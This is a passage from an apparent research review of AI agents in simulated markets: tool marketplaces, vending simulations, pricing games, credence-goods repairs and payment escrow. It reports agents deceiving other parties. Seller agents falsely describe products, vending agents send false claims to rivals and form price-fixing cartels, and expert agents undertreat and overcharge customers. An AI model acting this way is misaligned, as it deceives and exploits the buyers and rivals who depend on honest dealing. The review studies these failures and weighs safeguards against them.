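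With Gemini 3.8 Flash, buyers' success rate fell from 89% to about 30% on Amazon, barely better than choosing at random, and from 77% to 40% on Instagram. About half the claims in a typical description were not in the record its seller had seen.

### How the descriptions stopped being useful

The Gemini sellers copied whichever descriptions were winning. In one Amazon round, the descriptions of six tools opened with a sentence copied from the product scraper's description. Once the descriptions looked alike, buyers took the first tool on the list 61% to 79% of the time. Because the order was random, this amounted to picking at random. Between a quarter and two fifths of the questions went to tools that could answer almost nothing.

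The database of sellers' contact details shows how much a seller could gain by describing its product falsely. The database couldn't answer any of the 360 questions, and no buyer chose it while its seller, Gemini, described it truthfully. In round four, Gemini began presenting it as a product scraper, copying the fields and opening line of the real ones, and buyers chose it up to 53 times a round. Gemini returned to a truthful description twice, and each time buyers stopped choosing the database until Gemini copied the scrapers again. When any of the other four models was the seller, with the same buyer, the database ended the run with an honest description and no customers.

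Tang and colleagues reran the Amazon market for ten rounds with one sentence added to the sellers' instructions, telling them to describe only what the tool actually returns. Claude Code's success in the later rounds was 94%, compared with 41% under the original instruction, and unsupported claims fell from 3.9 to 0.8 per description. But the vendor writes a seller's instructions and may not want to add the sentence. It also may not always work, since according to Tang and colleagues, the merchants in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* invented product features even when told to be honest.

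Unlike customers of a real store, buyers saw no reviews, vendor names or usage counts, and they started each question with no memory of which tools had failed them before. A seller therefore lost no future business by exaggerating. Each seller model also ran inside its own company's agent software, so the comparison is between whole products. Bias towards a home product is unlikely to explain the result, since Tang and several co-authors work at Google, whose model came out worst. Gemini 3.8 Flash also counted the claims, but a second judge, Claude Opus 5, agreed with it on at least 97% of decisions in a random sample.

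### Buyers that take the first offer

The buyers in this experiment relied on list order only when the descriptions weren't useful. Earlier buyer agents chose less carefully. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) built a market in which agents acted for both customers and businesses, with up to 100 customers and 300 restaurants or building contractors. A customer's agent searched for businesses, asked about prices and features such as parking, received proposals and paid for one. A deal had value to the customer only if it included everything they had asked for, so the first proposal to arrive could easily be worthless.

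Every model tested had a severe bias towards the first proposal it received, which gave response speed a 10 to 30 times advantage over quality. A business that takes a minute to check whether it can meet a request will lose to one that answers at once. Businesses can therefore win sales by agreeing to requests without checking, even if none of them sets out to lie.

When the search tool returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total benefit (the value they received minus the price) fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they saw. Bansal and colleagues suspect that a longer list leads agents into more conversations with unsuitable businesses, whose offers then arrive early. When the search tool supplied only the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash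 came close to the best possible result.

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer buyers may be less biased toward the first offer to arrive. The newer buyers in *Toolflation* mostly ignored list order as long as the descriptions differed. This is only indirect evidence that the bias has faded, because position in a list isn't the same as order of arrival.

### Emails between rival businesses

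Competing agents may also mislead one another. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) examines this in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by the company Andon Labs. In a typical simulation, four agents each run a vending machine business at the same location for a simulated year, competing for the same customers. Each starts with $500 and pays a fee of $2 a day. The agents can email each other and trade stock or money. They are told to run a profitable business but are given no instructions about how to treat others.

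Li and colleagues collected 2,583 emails from 20 of these simulated years, covering 13 models, and classified them in three stages.

1. A language model read each email, without knowing which models had sent and received it, and looked for threats, manipulation, false statements and attempts to fix prices.
2. A model extracted checkable claims, such as "I have paid you", and ordinary code compared them with the simulation's records. A materially false claim made the email count as misaligned, whatever the first stage had concluded.
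3. Another model call examined a summary of the sender's reasoning just before it sent the email, to see whether it meant to mislead.

They labelled 12.6% of the emails misaligned, including at least one from every simulated year. About 65% of these contained false factual claims, and about 21% involved price fixing or other collusion.

Many of the emails given this label may not be lies. Most of the false claims were about past payments or deliveries of stock. The agents could have checked all 137 false payment claims against their own bank records, and in 73% of cases they had looked at those records within the past simulated day. Reasoning was available for 131 of the emails with false claims, and none of it showed an intention to deceive. Leaving those emails out lowers the rate to 7.5%. But for 69 emails that passed the first two stages, the reasoning showed that the sender was knowingly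 misrepresenting something, and a summary can leave out intentions that the full reasoning would reveal.

The classifier probably misses cases too. When one of the researchers labelled 50 emails by hand, the first stage caught only 57% of those the researcher considered misaligned. Two judges from other companies gave overall rates of 11.5% and 10.4%, so the choice of judge matters less than the choice of what to count.

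When at least one of a rival's last five emails to an agent was misaligned, the agent's odds of sending a misaligned email back were 1.65 times as high. That would raise a 10% chance to between 15% and 16%. When Li and colleagues compared each agent only with itself, the odds were still 1.42 times as high, so the link doesn't just reflect some agents being worse than others. Bad conduct may therefore spread from one agent to the next, although the data are observational and can't prove it.

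Low stock had a similar association, with odds 1.58 times as high. An agent running out of goods depends more on its rivals for supplies and may have more reason to pressure them. This result is less certain, because the odds ratio fell to 1.36 and 1.31 with the other two judges' labels, and neither figure is clearly different from no effect. Falling revenue had no detectable effect, but only 196 emails could be used to test it.

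More capable models were neither more nor less honest. Across 12 models, the rate of misaligned emails had effectively no correlation (−0.07) with the profit each model made when running the business alone. Strong models also didn't single out weak ones.

Li and colleagues compared the solo and competitive runs on profit and on how long the businesses survived. The same 12 models earned an average of $3,076 when they ran a vending business alone and $1,447 when they had rivals. The solo runs can't show how competition affects honesty, because an agent with no competitors has none to email. The 12.6% therefore has no baseline without competition.

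### Is competition the cause, or the model?

To show that competition makes sellers less honest, a researcher would have to run the same model with and without rivals, change nothing else, and measure its honesty both times. None of these experiments does all of this. El and Zou compare models before and after training to win, but have no control for the training itself. Pilgrim and colleagues have that control, but measure accuracy rather than honesty. *Toolflation* gives every seller nine rivals, so it has no comparison without competition.

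*Toolflation* does isolate the effect of the model's own disposition. The five seller models had the same instruction, the same information and the same reward for exaggerating. Four of them averaged no more than 0.7 unsupported claims per description, and the fifth averaged more than four. If competition alone determined honesty, their averages should have been similar. Tang and colleagues cite a similar result by Liu and colleagues, in which some models with an incentive to deceive their customers did so and others almost never did.

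Stronger incentives still led the model that was already exaggerating to exaggerate more. In one rerun, Tang and colleagues told sellers that their revenue depended entirely on being selected. Gemini 3.8 Flash's unsupported claims rose from 3.9 to 5.4 per description, and buyers' success fell from 41% to 30%. GPT-5.6 Sol stayed at 0.5, and its buyers did equally well under both instructions. This small test suggests that competitive pressure worsens existing exaggeration in some models and has little effect on others.

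That weakness may show up before a model sells anything. Gemini 3.8 Flash also had the highest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tests. One model is too few to establish a pattern, but it would be easy to test whether cheating rates predict honesty in a market. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) describes a simulated market built to find out whether sellers deceive because they are capable of it or because it is profitable. The vending emails are evidence against the capability explanation.

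A company's name is also a poor guide to how its models will behave. The rate of misaligned emails ranged from 3.5% to 38.1% across models, and versions from the same company differed far more than the company averages did. Some models sent as few as 21 emails, so their exact ranking is unreliable. But a vendor or marketplace that has tested one version can't assume the next will behave the same way.

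Competition could still make selling agents less honest by influencing which models vendors choose. The owner of the contact database would have had dozens of customers a round with Gemini 3.8 Flash as its seller and none with the other four models. An owner who saw this and cared only about sales would switch. None of the five experiments lets vendors switch models. All ten sellers in each *Toolflation* market shared a model, so those markets also don't show how a single exaggerating seller would fare among nine honest ones. A market in which vendors could see their sales and change models would test whether they keep using the four more restrained models when doing so loses them customers.

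## Do agents that set prices ruin each other or collude?

The ten tools in *Toolflation* all cost the same, so sellers could compete only through the tools' descriptions. Most vendors can also change their prices. Suppose three vendors hold the same hourly electricity data. Collecting it was expensive, but sending one more copy costs almost nothing, so each vendor gains from a sale at nearly any price. If their agents keep undercutting each other, no vendor earns back the cost of collecting the data, but if the agents learn not to undercut, the consultancy pays too much. Simulations have produced both outcomes.

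### How five sellers go bankrupt

Karten, Crow and Jin (2026), in *Agent Bazaar*, built a market they call the Crash. Five firms, each run by a language model, sell one good for 365 simulated days. Each day every firm sets a price and buys stock, and about 30 customers arrive. Each customer looks at a few firms chosen at random and buys from the cheapest. A firm starts with $500 and leaves for good once its cash falls below zero. Its profit for the day is

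profit = price × units sold − unit cost × units bought − overhead − 5% of its cash

The unit cost is $1, the overhead is $2, and the last item is a tax on cash holdings.

If the customers split evenly, six to a firm, a firm that charges 90 cents takes in $5.40 a day, pays $6 for stock and $2 in overhead, and so loses $2.60 before tax. The tax takes another $25 on the first day and less as the cash runs down. The firm goes bankrupt on day 47. Without the tax it would have lasted until day 193, so this unusual rule makes losses bankrupt a firm much sooner than in most real markets. Even a price above unit cost may not keep a firm solvent. With six customers it needs to charge $1.33 to cover its overhead, and at $1.20 it goes bankrupt three weeks later than at 90 cents.

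When each customer compared three firms, the bankruptcy rate was 0.87 for Gemini 3 Flash, 0.67 for GPT 5.4 and 0.00 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Karten and colleagues ran each setting with three random seeds, so these rates correspond to 13, 10 and 0 of 15 firms. Firms in the same market tend to fail together, so the evidence is closer to three observations per model than to fifteen, but the gap between Gemini and Claude is still unlikely to be due to chance.

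Low prices did not last after the collapse, because a firm that outlived its rivals could charge what it liked. Final prices averaged 3.42 times unit cost in the Gemini markets and 3.69 times in the GPT markets. The five Claude firms stayed in business and charged 1.94 times unit cost.

Letting customers compare more firms made collapse more likely, probably because a price cut then wins more customers. If all prices differ and no firm runs out of stock, a customer who sees three of the five firms finds the cheapest 60% of the time. On average, the cheapest firm then gets 18 of the 30 customers, the next gets 9, the third gets 3, and the two most expensive get none. If customers see all five firms, the cheapest gets everyone. If they see only one, each firm gets about six customers whatever it charges, so a price cut gains nothing.

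### Firms that refuse to follow prices down

Karten and colleagues then told some of the firms to act as "stabilizing firms" by keeping the price above unit cost (including overhead), buying stock cautiously, and not following competitors' price cuts. These firms also reviewed their own most successful days before each decision.

When each customer saw one firm, making three of the five firms stabilizing lowered the bankruptcy rate to between 0.13 and 0.20 for all three models. When customers saw three firms, Gemini's rate fell to 0.07 only when all five firms were stabilizing. With three stabilizing firms, the rates for Gemini and GPT stayed above 0.80, which for GPT was worse than with no stabilizing firms. This is probably because the other two firms took most of the customers. If those two were the cheapest, they would get 27 of the 30 customers, and the three stabilizing firms could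 not cover their overhead with the remaining three customers. When customers saw all five firms, the rate stayed above 0.65 for every model, even when every firm was stabilizing.

Training worked better than instructions. Karten and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen 3.5 9B, by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for good market outcomes. They began with markets in which all five firms were stabilizing and made them harder as survival improved. The share of firms that survived rose from 21% to 87%. Among ordinary competitors, 68% survived alongside the trained model, compared with none before training. But the training markets lasted only 32 days, less time than the firm charging 90 cents takes to fail, and the opponents were copies of a model that never adapted.

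The trained firms' price settled near $2.00, twice the unit cost. The market was stable, and customers paid about 50% more than a firm with six customers needs to charge to break even.

### How sellers can collude without talking

Sellers collude tacitly when they keep prices above the competitive level without agreeing to. Each avoids undercutting the others because it expects them to retaliate. Economists usually take the competitive level to be the Nash equilibrium, the price at which no seller could earn more in the current period by changing its own price alone. The monopoly price is the one that would maximise the sellers' joint profit.

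*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) describes a simulated market with four sellers and a unit cost of 1. Each seller earns 0.08 per period if all charge the competitive price of 1.33, and 0.20 if all charge the monopoly price of 2.05. A seller that cuts its price to 1.50 while the others stay at 2.05 earns 0.34, a gain of 0.14. If the others notice and return to the competitive price for good, that seller earns 0.12 less in every later period than it would have if all had stayed at the monopoly price.

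Whether the cut pays depends on how much the seller cares about later periods. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, derive the condition for two sellers, and the same reasoning applies to four. The cut does not pay if

δ ≥ gain / (gain + ρ × loss)

Here δ is what a dollar of profit in the next period is worth to the seller now, and ρ is the probability that rivals detect a price cut. If they always detect it, the threshold for δ is 0.14 / 0.26, or 54 cents. If they detect it half the time, the threshold rises to 70 cents. Collusion therefore needs patient sellers that can watch one another, and software can easily meet both conditions.

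The worry that pricing agents will collude predates language models. In 2020 Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello studied Q-learning programs, which learn by trial and error how profitable each price is. Two such programs settled on prices above the competitive level. As Lee recounts, they punished a price cut and then returned to the high price, as colluding firms would, though later researchers have argued that some results of this kind come from programs that explore too little. In 2024 Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer put GPT-4 agents in the same market and told them to maximise long-run profit. Prices rose quickly, and the agents' written plans included concerns about price wars.

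Agents can collude even when they run on a cheap model. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports tacit collusion with an open model of only 7 billion parameters, even though the agents began near the competitive price. If anything, adding random noise made the collusion slightly worse.

### Does variety break collusion up?

In most of these experiments, every seller ran the same program, which real competitors often won't do. Lee cites a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, which found that margins rose after both stations in a local duopoly adopted pricing software, but not when only one did.

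Keppo and colleagues tested how differences between two agents affect collusion, using an open DeepSeek model and running each pairing ten times for up to 1,000 periods. Two patient agents settled at a price of 1.80, which is 22% above the competitive level. The gap fell to 10% when one agent was instructed to consider only immediate profit, and to 7% when only one agent could see its rival's past prices. A language model paired with a Q-learning program never reached a stable price, and prices ended 2% to 8% above the competitive level. A large and a small version of the same model colluded almost as well as two large ones, at 21%, but took more than twice as long to get there. The larger model set the price and the smaller one learned to follow.

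Keppo and colleagues also conclude that additional sellers break up collusion. They compare every price with 1.47, however, which is the competitive price for two sellers. That price falls as more sellers join. Recalculating it from the same demand formula gives a less reassuring picture:

| Sellers | Competitive price | Price reached | Excess over competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.47 | 1.80 | 22% |
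| 3 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 46% |
| 4 | 1.33 | 1.63 | 23% |
| 5 | 1.31 | 1.51 | 15% |

In these runs, adding sellers made collusion slower and less stable but did not restore competition. Three sellers reached the full monopoly price for a market of their size. Four sellers took 542 periods to settle, compared with 195 for two, but kept prices just as far above the competitive level. With five sellers, prices never settled, but even the lowest final price was on average about 15% above the competitive level.

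Lee's experiment raises doubts about the value of using different models. It tested the cheapest model from each of four companies in markets with four sellers. Either all four sellers used the same model, two sellers used one model and two used another, or each seller used a different model. Each combination ran 20 times for 200 periods. Lee measured how much of the extra profit from monopoly pricing the sellers captured. When all four used the same model, they captured 79% with Claude, 72% with Gemini, 24% with DeepSeek and none with GPT.

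Markets that mixed different models were, on average, no less collusive than markets where every agent used the same model. Only the market with all four models was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. In the other mixed markets, the result depended on which models competed. Gemini opened with the highest prices and pulled its rivals' prices up, so mixed markets that included it were more collusive than the single-model markets of the models involved. Claude colluded well with itself, but it followed other models' prices down, so mixed markets that included it were less collusive.

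Gemini raised the price but earned less than Claude or DeepSeek in mixed markets, because those two charged a few cents less and Gemini responded to a new undercut only about one time in five. This makes it harder to say who should be held responsible for the high price.

High prices aren't always a sign of collusion. Lee's GPT sellers earned no monopoly profit because their prices drifted above the monopoly level, where too many customers stop buying. Two GPT sellers were enough to prevent any market from settling. In a smaller test by Keppo and colleagues, two patient GPT-5-mini agents settled at a price of 2.31, well above the monopoly price of 1.92. Customers pay too much in such a market, and the sellers would also earn more if they charged less.

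### What sellers see and remember

The same kind of agent can price high or low depending on how a firm sets it up. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in a harsher market, where the cheapest seller gets every customer. Agents that read the full price history, including their rivals' prices, and chose one price each period kept prices high. Other agents saw a summary of their own profits and periodically chose a set of prices and a probability for each, which a program used to draw the actual price. Their prices moved towards cost. The two designs differ in several ways, so the result does not show that the price history caused the difference. But an authority could examine the model and its instructions and still miss what makes prices high.

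Memory also helps sellers stay at a price they have found. In a pilot for *Sticky Collusion* (2026), pairs of GPT-6-Luna agents reached collusive prices in three of five markets. When both agents stayed, both prices remained in the collusive range in all 30 of the following periods (ten per market). When a new agent without memories replaced one of them, both prices were in that range in 9 of 30 periods, and when both agents were new, in 1 of 30. Resetting the agents ended the collusion, but the newcomers opened with prices above the monopoly level, which left customers worse off, at least for a while.

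Seeing other sellers' prices can also drive prices down, as it did in the simulated job market of Chiu and colleagues. A plausible reason for the difference is that two sellers who meet every period can each tell when the other cuts its price and retaliate, while a bidder in a crowd that lowers its price to punish one rival also hurts all the others and itself.

### Cartels and would-be monopolies in the vending simulation

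In Vending-Bench Arena, agents can fix prices openly by email. Futurism reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had formed a cartel there. In one email that Li and colleagues studied, the model proposed charging $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water.

Later models went further. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations. It also planned to make a competitor dependent on it for wholesale supply and then dictate that competitor's prices. This would have given it much of a monopolist's power while the two businesses still appeared to compete.

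Many of these cartels were short-lived. In one game, the agents bought drinks for $1.50 a bottle. GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals to charge at least $2.15, then charged $2.14 itself, according to a TechCrunch report summarised by the blogger Manton Reece (2026). Claude Opus 5 broke 11 truces across its runs, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. The model also recognised that price-fixing could violate US antitrust law, but later moved towards similar arrangements.

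Whether a model colludes can change completely from one version to the next. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered and rejected collusion about thirty times and never took part. GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 did not collude either, and all three models still made money, with average final balances between $7,930 and $10,530. However, Opus 5.5 continued to lie to suppliers.

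### Why a rule against one failure can cause the other

The restraint that keeps sellers solvent may also keep prices high. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the model that avoided bankruptcy in the Crash, and Claude Haiku 4.5 captured the largest share of monopoly profit in Lee's markets. These are different models in different markets, so this evidence is only suggestive.

If a marketplace told five competitors to act as stabilizing firms and hold their prices whatever the others did, customers would see five sellers charging well above cost and none undercutting the others, just as they would with a cartel. The score that Karten and colleagues use to compare models doesn't distinguish the two either. It rewards survival, steady prices and profit, and it measures "welfare" in the Crash by the market's survival. It doesn't penalise high prices, so a disciplined cartel would score well.

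Telling agents not to collude can push prices below the competitive level. Keppo and colleagues told pairs of GPT-5-mini agents to avoid colluding, without saying how. Two patient agents then charged an average of 1.04, well below the competitive price and barely above the unit cost of 1. Their market has no overhead or bankruptcy, so the low prices only helped customers. Under the rules of the Crash, six sales at that price would cover 24 cents of a $2 overhead. Prices this low would also remove the premium that Klein and Leffler argue gives sellers a reason to stay honest. The instruction may also fail. Lee cites an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which a ban in the agents' instructions did not reduce collusion, but outside enforcement did.

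Helping customers compare sellers weakens collusion, because a seller that undercuts the others gains more customers. It has a similar drawback, though, because this larger gain also drove firms in the Crash to price below cost.

Limiting what sellers know about one another's prices looks more promising. Keppo and colleagues found less collusion when one of two agents lost access to this information, and limiting it slowed undercutting in Chiu and colleagues' job market. Nobody has tested this approach in a market where both collusion and ruinous undercutting can occur, and it would be hard to apply to a shop whose prices any agent can look up.

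A narrower price floor that requires each firm only to cover its own costs would not avoid the problem in the Crash, because the floor there depends on how many customers a firm has. It is $1.33 for a firm with six customers, $1.67 for one with three, and $1.07 for one that serves all 30. A firm that lost customers would have to raise its price and would then lose more, while the largest seller could legally undercut the others until it was the only one left.

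## What goes wrong when a buyer cannot check what it paid for?

In the pricing simulations every seller offered the same good, so a customer could safely buy from the cheapest. The consultancy's research agent can't, because three vendors may all sell hourly electricity prices for 2025 when only one of the files is accurate. After paying its five cents, the agent may need to check that the payment reached the vendor, that a file came back, and that the prices in the file are right.

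### Payment, delivery and quality

Anyone can look up the research agent's payment on the blockchain, but if no file arrives, the agent will know and still can't easily prove it to anyone else. Zhang and colleagues note that x402 keeps no joint record of payment and service. Any evidence of what the buyer received sits in separate logs that someone has to match to the transfer afterwards.

Public records may contain little that links a payment to what the seller delivered. Sun, Xiong and colleagues collected feedback on the first 10,000 agents in an Ethereum registry for their October 2026 review, *SoK: Decentralized Agent Economic Infrastructure*. None of the 219 feedback documents they could read named a task in the fields they searched. They traced two to confirmed payments, but neither identified what the seller had delivered.

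Proof of quality is the rarest kind of proof. The same review checked whether 12 systems and standards for agent commerce reliably reject work that doesn't meet the agreed requirements. None did so fully, seven did so partly or under extra assumptions, and five did not do so at all. The five include AP2 and x402, because they only authorise payments.

### A market for repairs that the buyer can't judge

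Economists study credence goods with a market game that Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter ran with human players in 2011. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) and *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) use the same game with language models.

Suppose the consultancy wants to hire an expert agent to repair its corrupt price file. The problem is equally likely to be big or small, and only the expert can tell which. A cheap treatment costs the expert 2 and fixes only small problems, while an expensive one costs 6 and fixes both. A working file is worth 10 to the consultancy, and a broken one is worth nothing. Four experts each post a whole-number price for each treatment. Four consumers like the consultancy then each either choose an expert and pay for whatever treatment it decides on, or stay out of the market and keep 1.6.

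An expert can undertreat (use the cheap treatment on a big problem), overtreat (use the expensive one on a small problem) or overcharge (bill for the expensive treatment after using the cheap one). The experiments compare three rules. With no rule, the expert may do any of these. Under verifiability, the consumer can see which treatment it got, so the bill must match. Under liability, the expert must solve the problem but may bill for either treatment. An expert who has posted prices of 3 and 7 earns the following:

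| Problem | What the expert does | Earns | No rule | Verifiability | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big | Expensive treatment, charges 7 (honest) | 1 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Big | Cheap treatment, charges 7 (undertreats and overcharges) | 5 | Allowed | Barred | Barred |
| Big | Cheap treatment, charges 3 (undertreats) | 1 | Allowed | Allowed | Barred |
| Small | Cheap treatment, charges 3 (honest) | 1 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
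| Small | Cheap treatment, charges 7 (overcharges) | 5 | Allowed | Barred | Allowed |
| Small | Expensive treatment, charges 7 (overtreats) | 1 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

With no rule, a selfish expert always uses the cheap treatment and charges the high price, so big problems are never solved. A consumer who anticipates this expects a working file half the time, for an average gain of 5 minus the high price. That beats 1.6 only if the high price is 3 or less. Competition should therefore push the high price down to 3, leaving the expert with 1 and the consumer with an average of 2.

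Verifiability should do better, because consumers can work out an expert's incentives from its prices. If the cheap treatment is priced at 3 and the expensive one at 7, the expert earns 1 either way. It has no reason to cheat, and the theory assumes that it then stays honest, so the consumer can expect a payoff of 5. If the cheap treatment is priced at 4 instead, the expert earns 2 from it and only 1 from the expensive one, so it will undertreat. The consumer can then expect a payoff of only 1 and should stay out of the market.

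Under liability, a selfish expert always charges the high price, which competition should push down to 5. The expert then loses 1 on each big problem and makes 3 on each small one. The consumer keeps 5, as under verifiability. Overcharging moves money from consumer to expert but leaves no problem unsolved. The four consumers and four experts together should earn 24 under either rule, compared with 12 when there is no rule.

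### What AI experts and consumers did

Erlei used Claude 3.5 Sonnet for all eight players and ran 40 markets per condition. Erlei and Meub used GPT-5.1 and ran 50 per condition. Experts stated how they would treat and charge each consumer even if none came, so their intentions are known even in markets without trade. Erlei also ran the game with about 300 human experts and 300 human consumers. The AI results below are for experts with no stated objective.

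| Rule | Claude consumers who traded | GPT consumers who traded | Human consumers who traded | What most AI experts intended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | about 65% | Undertreat and overcharge |
| Verifiability | 0% | 100% | about 65% | Undertreat |
| Liability | 100% | 100% | about 80% | Overcharge |

Liability kept every AI consumer in the market, whichever model played and whatever objective the experts had, but it didn't make the experts honest. Claude experts always overcharged when they had no stated objective or when Erlei told them to maximise their own profit, and they overcharged 92% of the time when told to maximise the joint payoff. But experts told to care about fairness charged the honest price in 98% of cases. As a result, Claude experts with no stated objective took 12 of the 24 available, three times what the theory predicts. GPT experts charged about 8 for either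 treatment, which left consumers with 2, slightly more than the 1.6 they could have had by staying out.

Verifiability failed because the AI players didn't reason about margins. The GPT experts charged an average of 4 and 7 for the two treatments. Undertreating is profitable at those prices, so consumers should stay out, yet every consumer bought. When Erlei and Meub told the experts to maximise their own profit, the experts charged 5 and 9, which gave both treatments the same margin. Equal margins signal honesty in theory, but no consumer bought. Staying out was the right choice, because these experts still intended to undertreat.

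The human experts cheated less. Between 15% and 20% chose to overcharge, and about 30% planned to cheat at least one consumer. With no rule, people were less willing to buy from an AI expert (44% to 50%, depending on the data the model had seen) than from a human one (66%). Under a liability rule, this difference disappeared.

Repeated play brought the GPT consumers back to the market but did not make the experts honest. Erlei and Meub ran 15 markets per condition for 16 rounds. Prices fell, and 77% of consumers traded when there was no rule and no way to recognise an expert from one round to the next. But experts with no stated objective intended to undertreat 99.8% of big problems, and verifiability raised this to 100%. In the 2011 experiment with people, verifiability cut undertreatment from 73% to 53%.

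Erlei and Meub also report that these GPT markets achieved 47% of the possible gains with no rule and only 9% under verifiability. This comparison is unreliable because nearly every expert used the cheap treatment, so the gains depended on how many consumers happened to have small problems. The reported earnings imply that about 63% of treated consumers had small problems with no rule and about 40% did under verifiability, although the design calls for 50%.

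Another of Erlei's experiments suggests a different remedy, which is to show consumers the objective given to the seller's agent. Human experts could hand their decisions to a language model and choose its objective. When consumers could see that objective, experts whose models maximised the joint payoff won customers from the selfish ones, and the market became highly efficient even with no rule. The gain disappeared when the objective was hidden. A real buyer would need proof that the seller's agent runs on the instructions the seller advertises.

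In the experiments, the program enforced liability by preventing an expert from leaving a problem unsolved. In a real market, liability also requires someone to prove that the repair failed, which is easy if the file won't open and hard if a few hundred of its prices are wrong.

### Who should go first?

Even when quality is easy to judge, one party usually has to act before the other. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A402* that x402 exposes both sides to a loss in a single purchase. The vendor prepares the file before the payment is final, so it may work for nothing if the buyer's wallet is empty at settlement. The buyer pays before the file arrives, so a dishonest or broken server can take the money without sending the file.

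Sun and colleagues ran x402's reference software on a local test blockchain and deliberately triggered faults of this kind. With the default settings, the service did the work before payment failed in both of the two cases tested. Moving payment to the start shifted the risk from seller to buyer. The service never worked unpaid, but in both of two other cases the buyer paid and got nothing, and trying again didn't help.

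They also found that a payment signed for one item could buy a different item at the same price. Having the buyer sign the exact request fixed this, but it did not help a buyer who had paid and received nothing. The tests used only a few constructed cases, so they show what can go wrong but not how often.

### Escrow and the power of the evaluator

With escrow, neither side has to go first. Under ERC-8183, a draft standard for the Ethereum blockchain, the buyer locks the payment in a contract, which is a program on the blockchain. The seller submits its work, and an evaluator chosen by the buyer approves or rejects it. Approval releases the money to the seller, and rejection returns it to the buyer. If the evaluator hasn't answered by the deadline, the buyer can claim a refund.

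The record of such a deal proves that the evaluator approved the work, but not that the work was good, because the contract doesn't check the work itself. The evaluator also doesn't have to post a deposit, so a seller could bribe it with no more than the value of the future work the evaluator stands to lose.

Sun and colleagues tested the contract on a task with only one right answer, computing a document's digital fingerprint. They compared three ways of approving the work, and their tests included wrong submissions and an evaluator that did not respond.

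| Who can approve | Wrong work paid for | Correct work paid for |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator, without any check | 12 of 12 | 8 of 16 |
| The evaluator, after an automatic check of the answer | 0 of 12 | 8 of 16 |
| Anyone, including the seller, after the same check | 0 of 12 | 16 of 16 |

An automatic check stopped payment for wrong work, but honest sellers still went unpaid in half the cases because only the evaluator could release the money. Letting sellers trigger the check themselves fixed this. An evaluator's failure to respond deserves as much attention as its mistakes, because a buyer that secretly controls the evaluator could collect the work, wait for the deadline and take its money back.

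The review found the same weakness when AI models did the work. Eight models each computed fingerprints for eight documents, and all 64 were correct. The researchers then replaced each answer with a different one. The unchecked escrow paid for all 64 substitutes, while the automatic check rejected every one. So a buyer can pay for a wrong result even when the agent is able to do the job correctly.

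### Paying and delivering in one step

A402 removes the human or AI evaluator and makes payment unlock the file. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner can't read or alter. The environment can issue an attestation, a signed statement of which program it is running. The buyer first locks a deposit on the blockchain, and one deposit can cover many purchases. Each purchase then takes four steps.

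1. A service that manages the deposit for the buyer, called a vault, sets the price aside and forwards the request.
2. The seller's program runs in its sealed environment and encrypts the result with a new secret number, t. It sends the vault the encrypted file and a signature that is incomplete without t.
3. The vault checks that t would complete the signature and approves the payment on that condition.
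4. To collect its money, the seller must reveal t, either to the vault directly or by publishing the completed signature on the blockchain.

The incomplete signature makes the exchange fair because the seller can't take the money without giving away the key. In the simplest version of the method, the completed signature equals the incomplete one plus t, so the vault can find t by subtraction and decrypt the file.

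Li, Wang and colleagues measured a delay of about a third of a second per request, which is fast enough for small purchases. Their system proves that an approved program ran and that the buyer got its output if and only if the buyer paid, but not that the output is true. If the approved program copies rows from a database of invented prices, the sealed environment will still attest that the program ran. The guarantee also assumes that nobody has broken into the hardware, and the paper does not analyse attacks that read secrets from a chip's physical behaviour.

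### Receipts for the work

*TessPay* (Goenka, Pathak and Asthana, 2026) proposes an escrow that pays based on evidence of how the seller's agent did the job. As the agent works, the TLSNotary protocol produces cryptographic receipts for its exchanges with websites, tools and AI models. The system combines these receipts with hardware attestations and a fingerprint of the agent's instructions and tools, then checks the bundle against conditions fixed in advance. The escrow pays the seller if the bundle passes and refunds the buyer if it doesn't.

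Such receipts can show that a vendor's agent fetched 8,760 hourly prices from the grid operator's website, which would be good evidence that it didn't invent them. They are less useful for checking work that involves judgement. For a note on the Spanish electricity market, they would prove that a model wrote the analysis after reading certain pages, but not that the analysis was correct.

Full receipts are also too expensive for small purchases. TessPay uses them for payments between $10 and $1,000, and adds more witnesses and delays for larger ones. For payments below $10, it may accept a simple receipt from the seller's service and settle many payments together. Nearly all the x402 payments described earlier would fall into this tier. Goenka and colleagues assess their design by reasoning through possible attacks, so how well it would work in a live market is unknown.

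### When the evaluator makes the seller's mistakes

When no program can check the work and no person has time to, the obvious evaluator is another language model, but models tend to share errors. If the vendor's model fills a gap in the data with a price that seems plausible for a night in March, an evaluator with similar training will probably rate it as plausible too.

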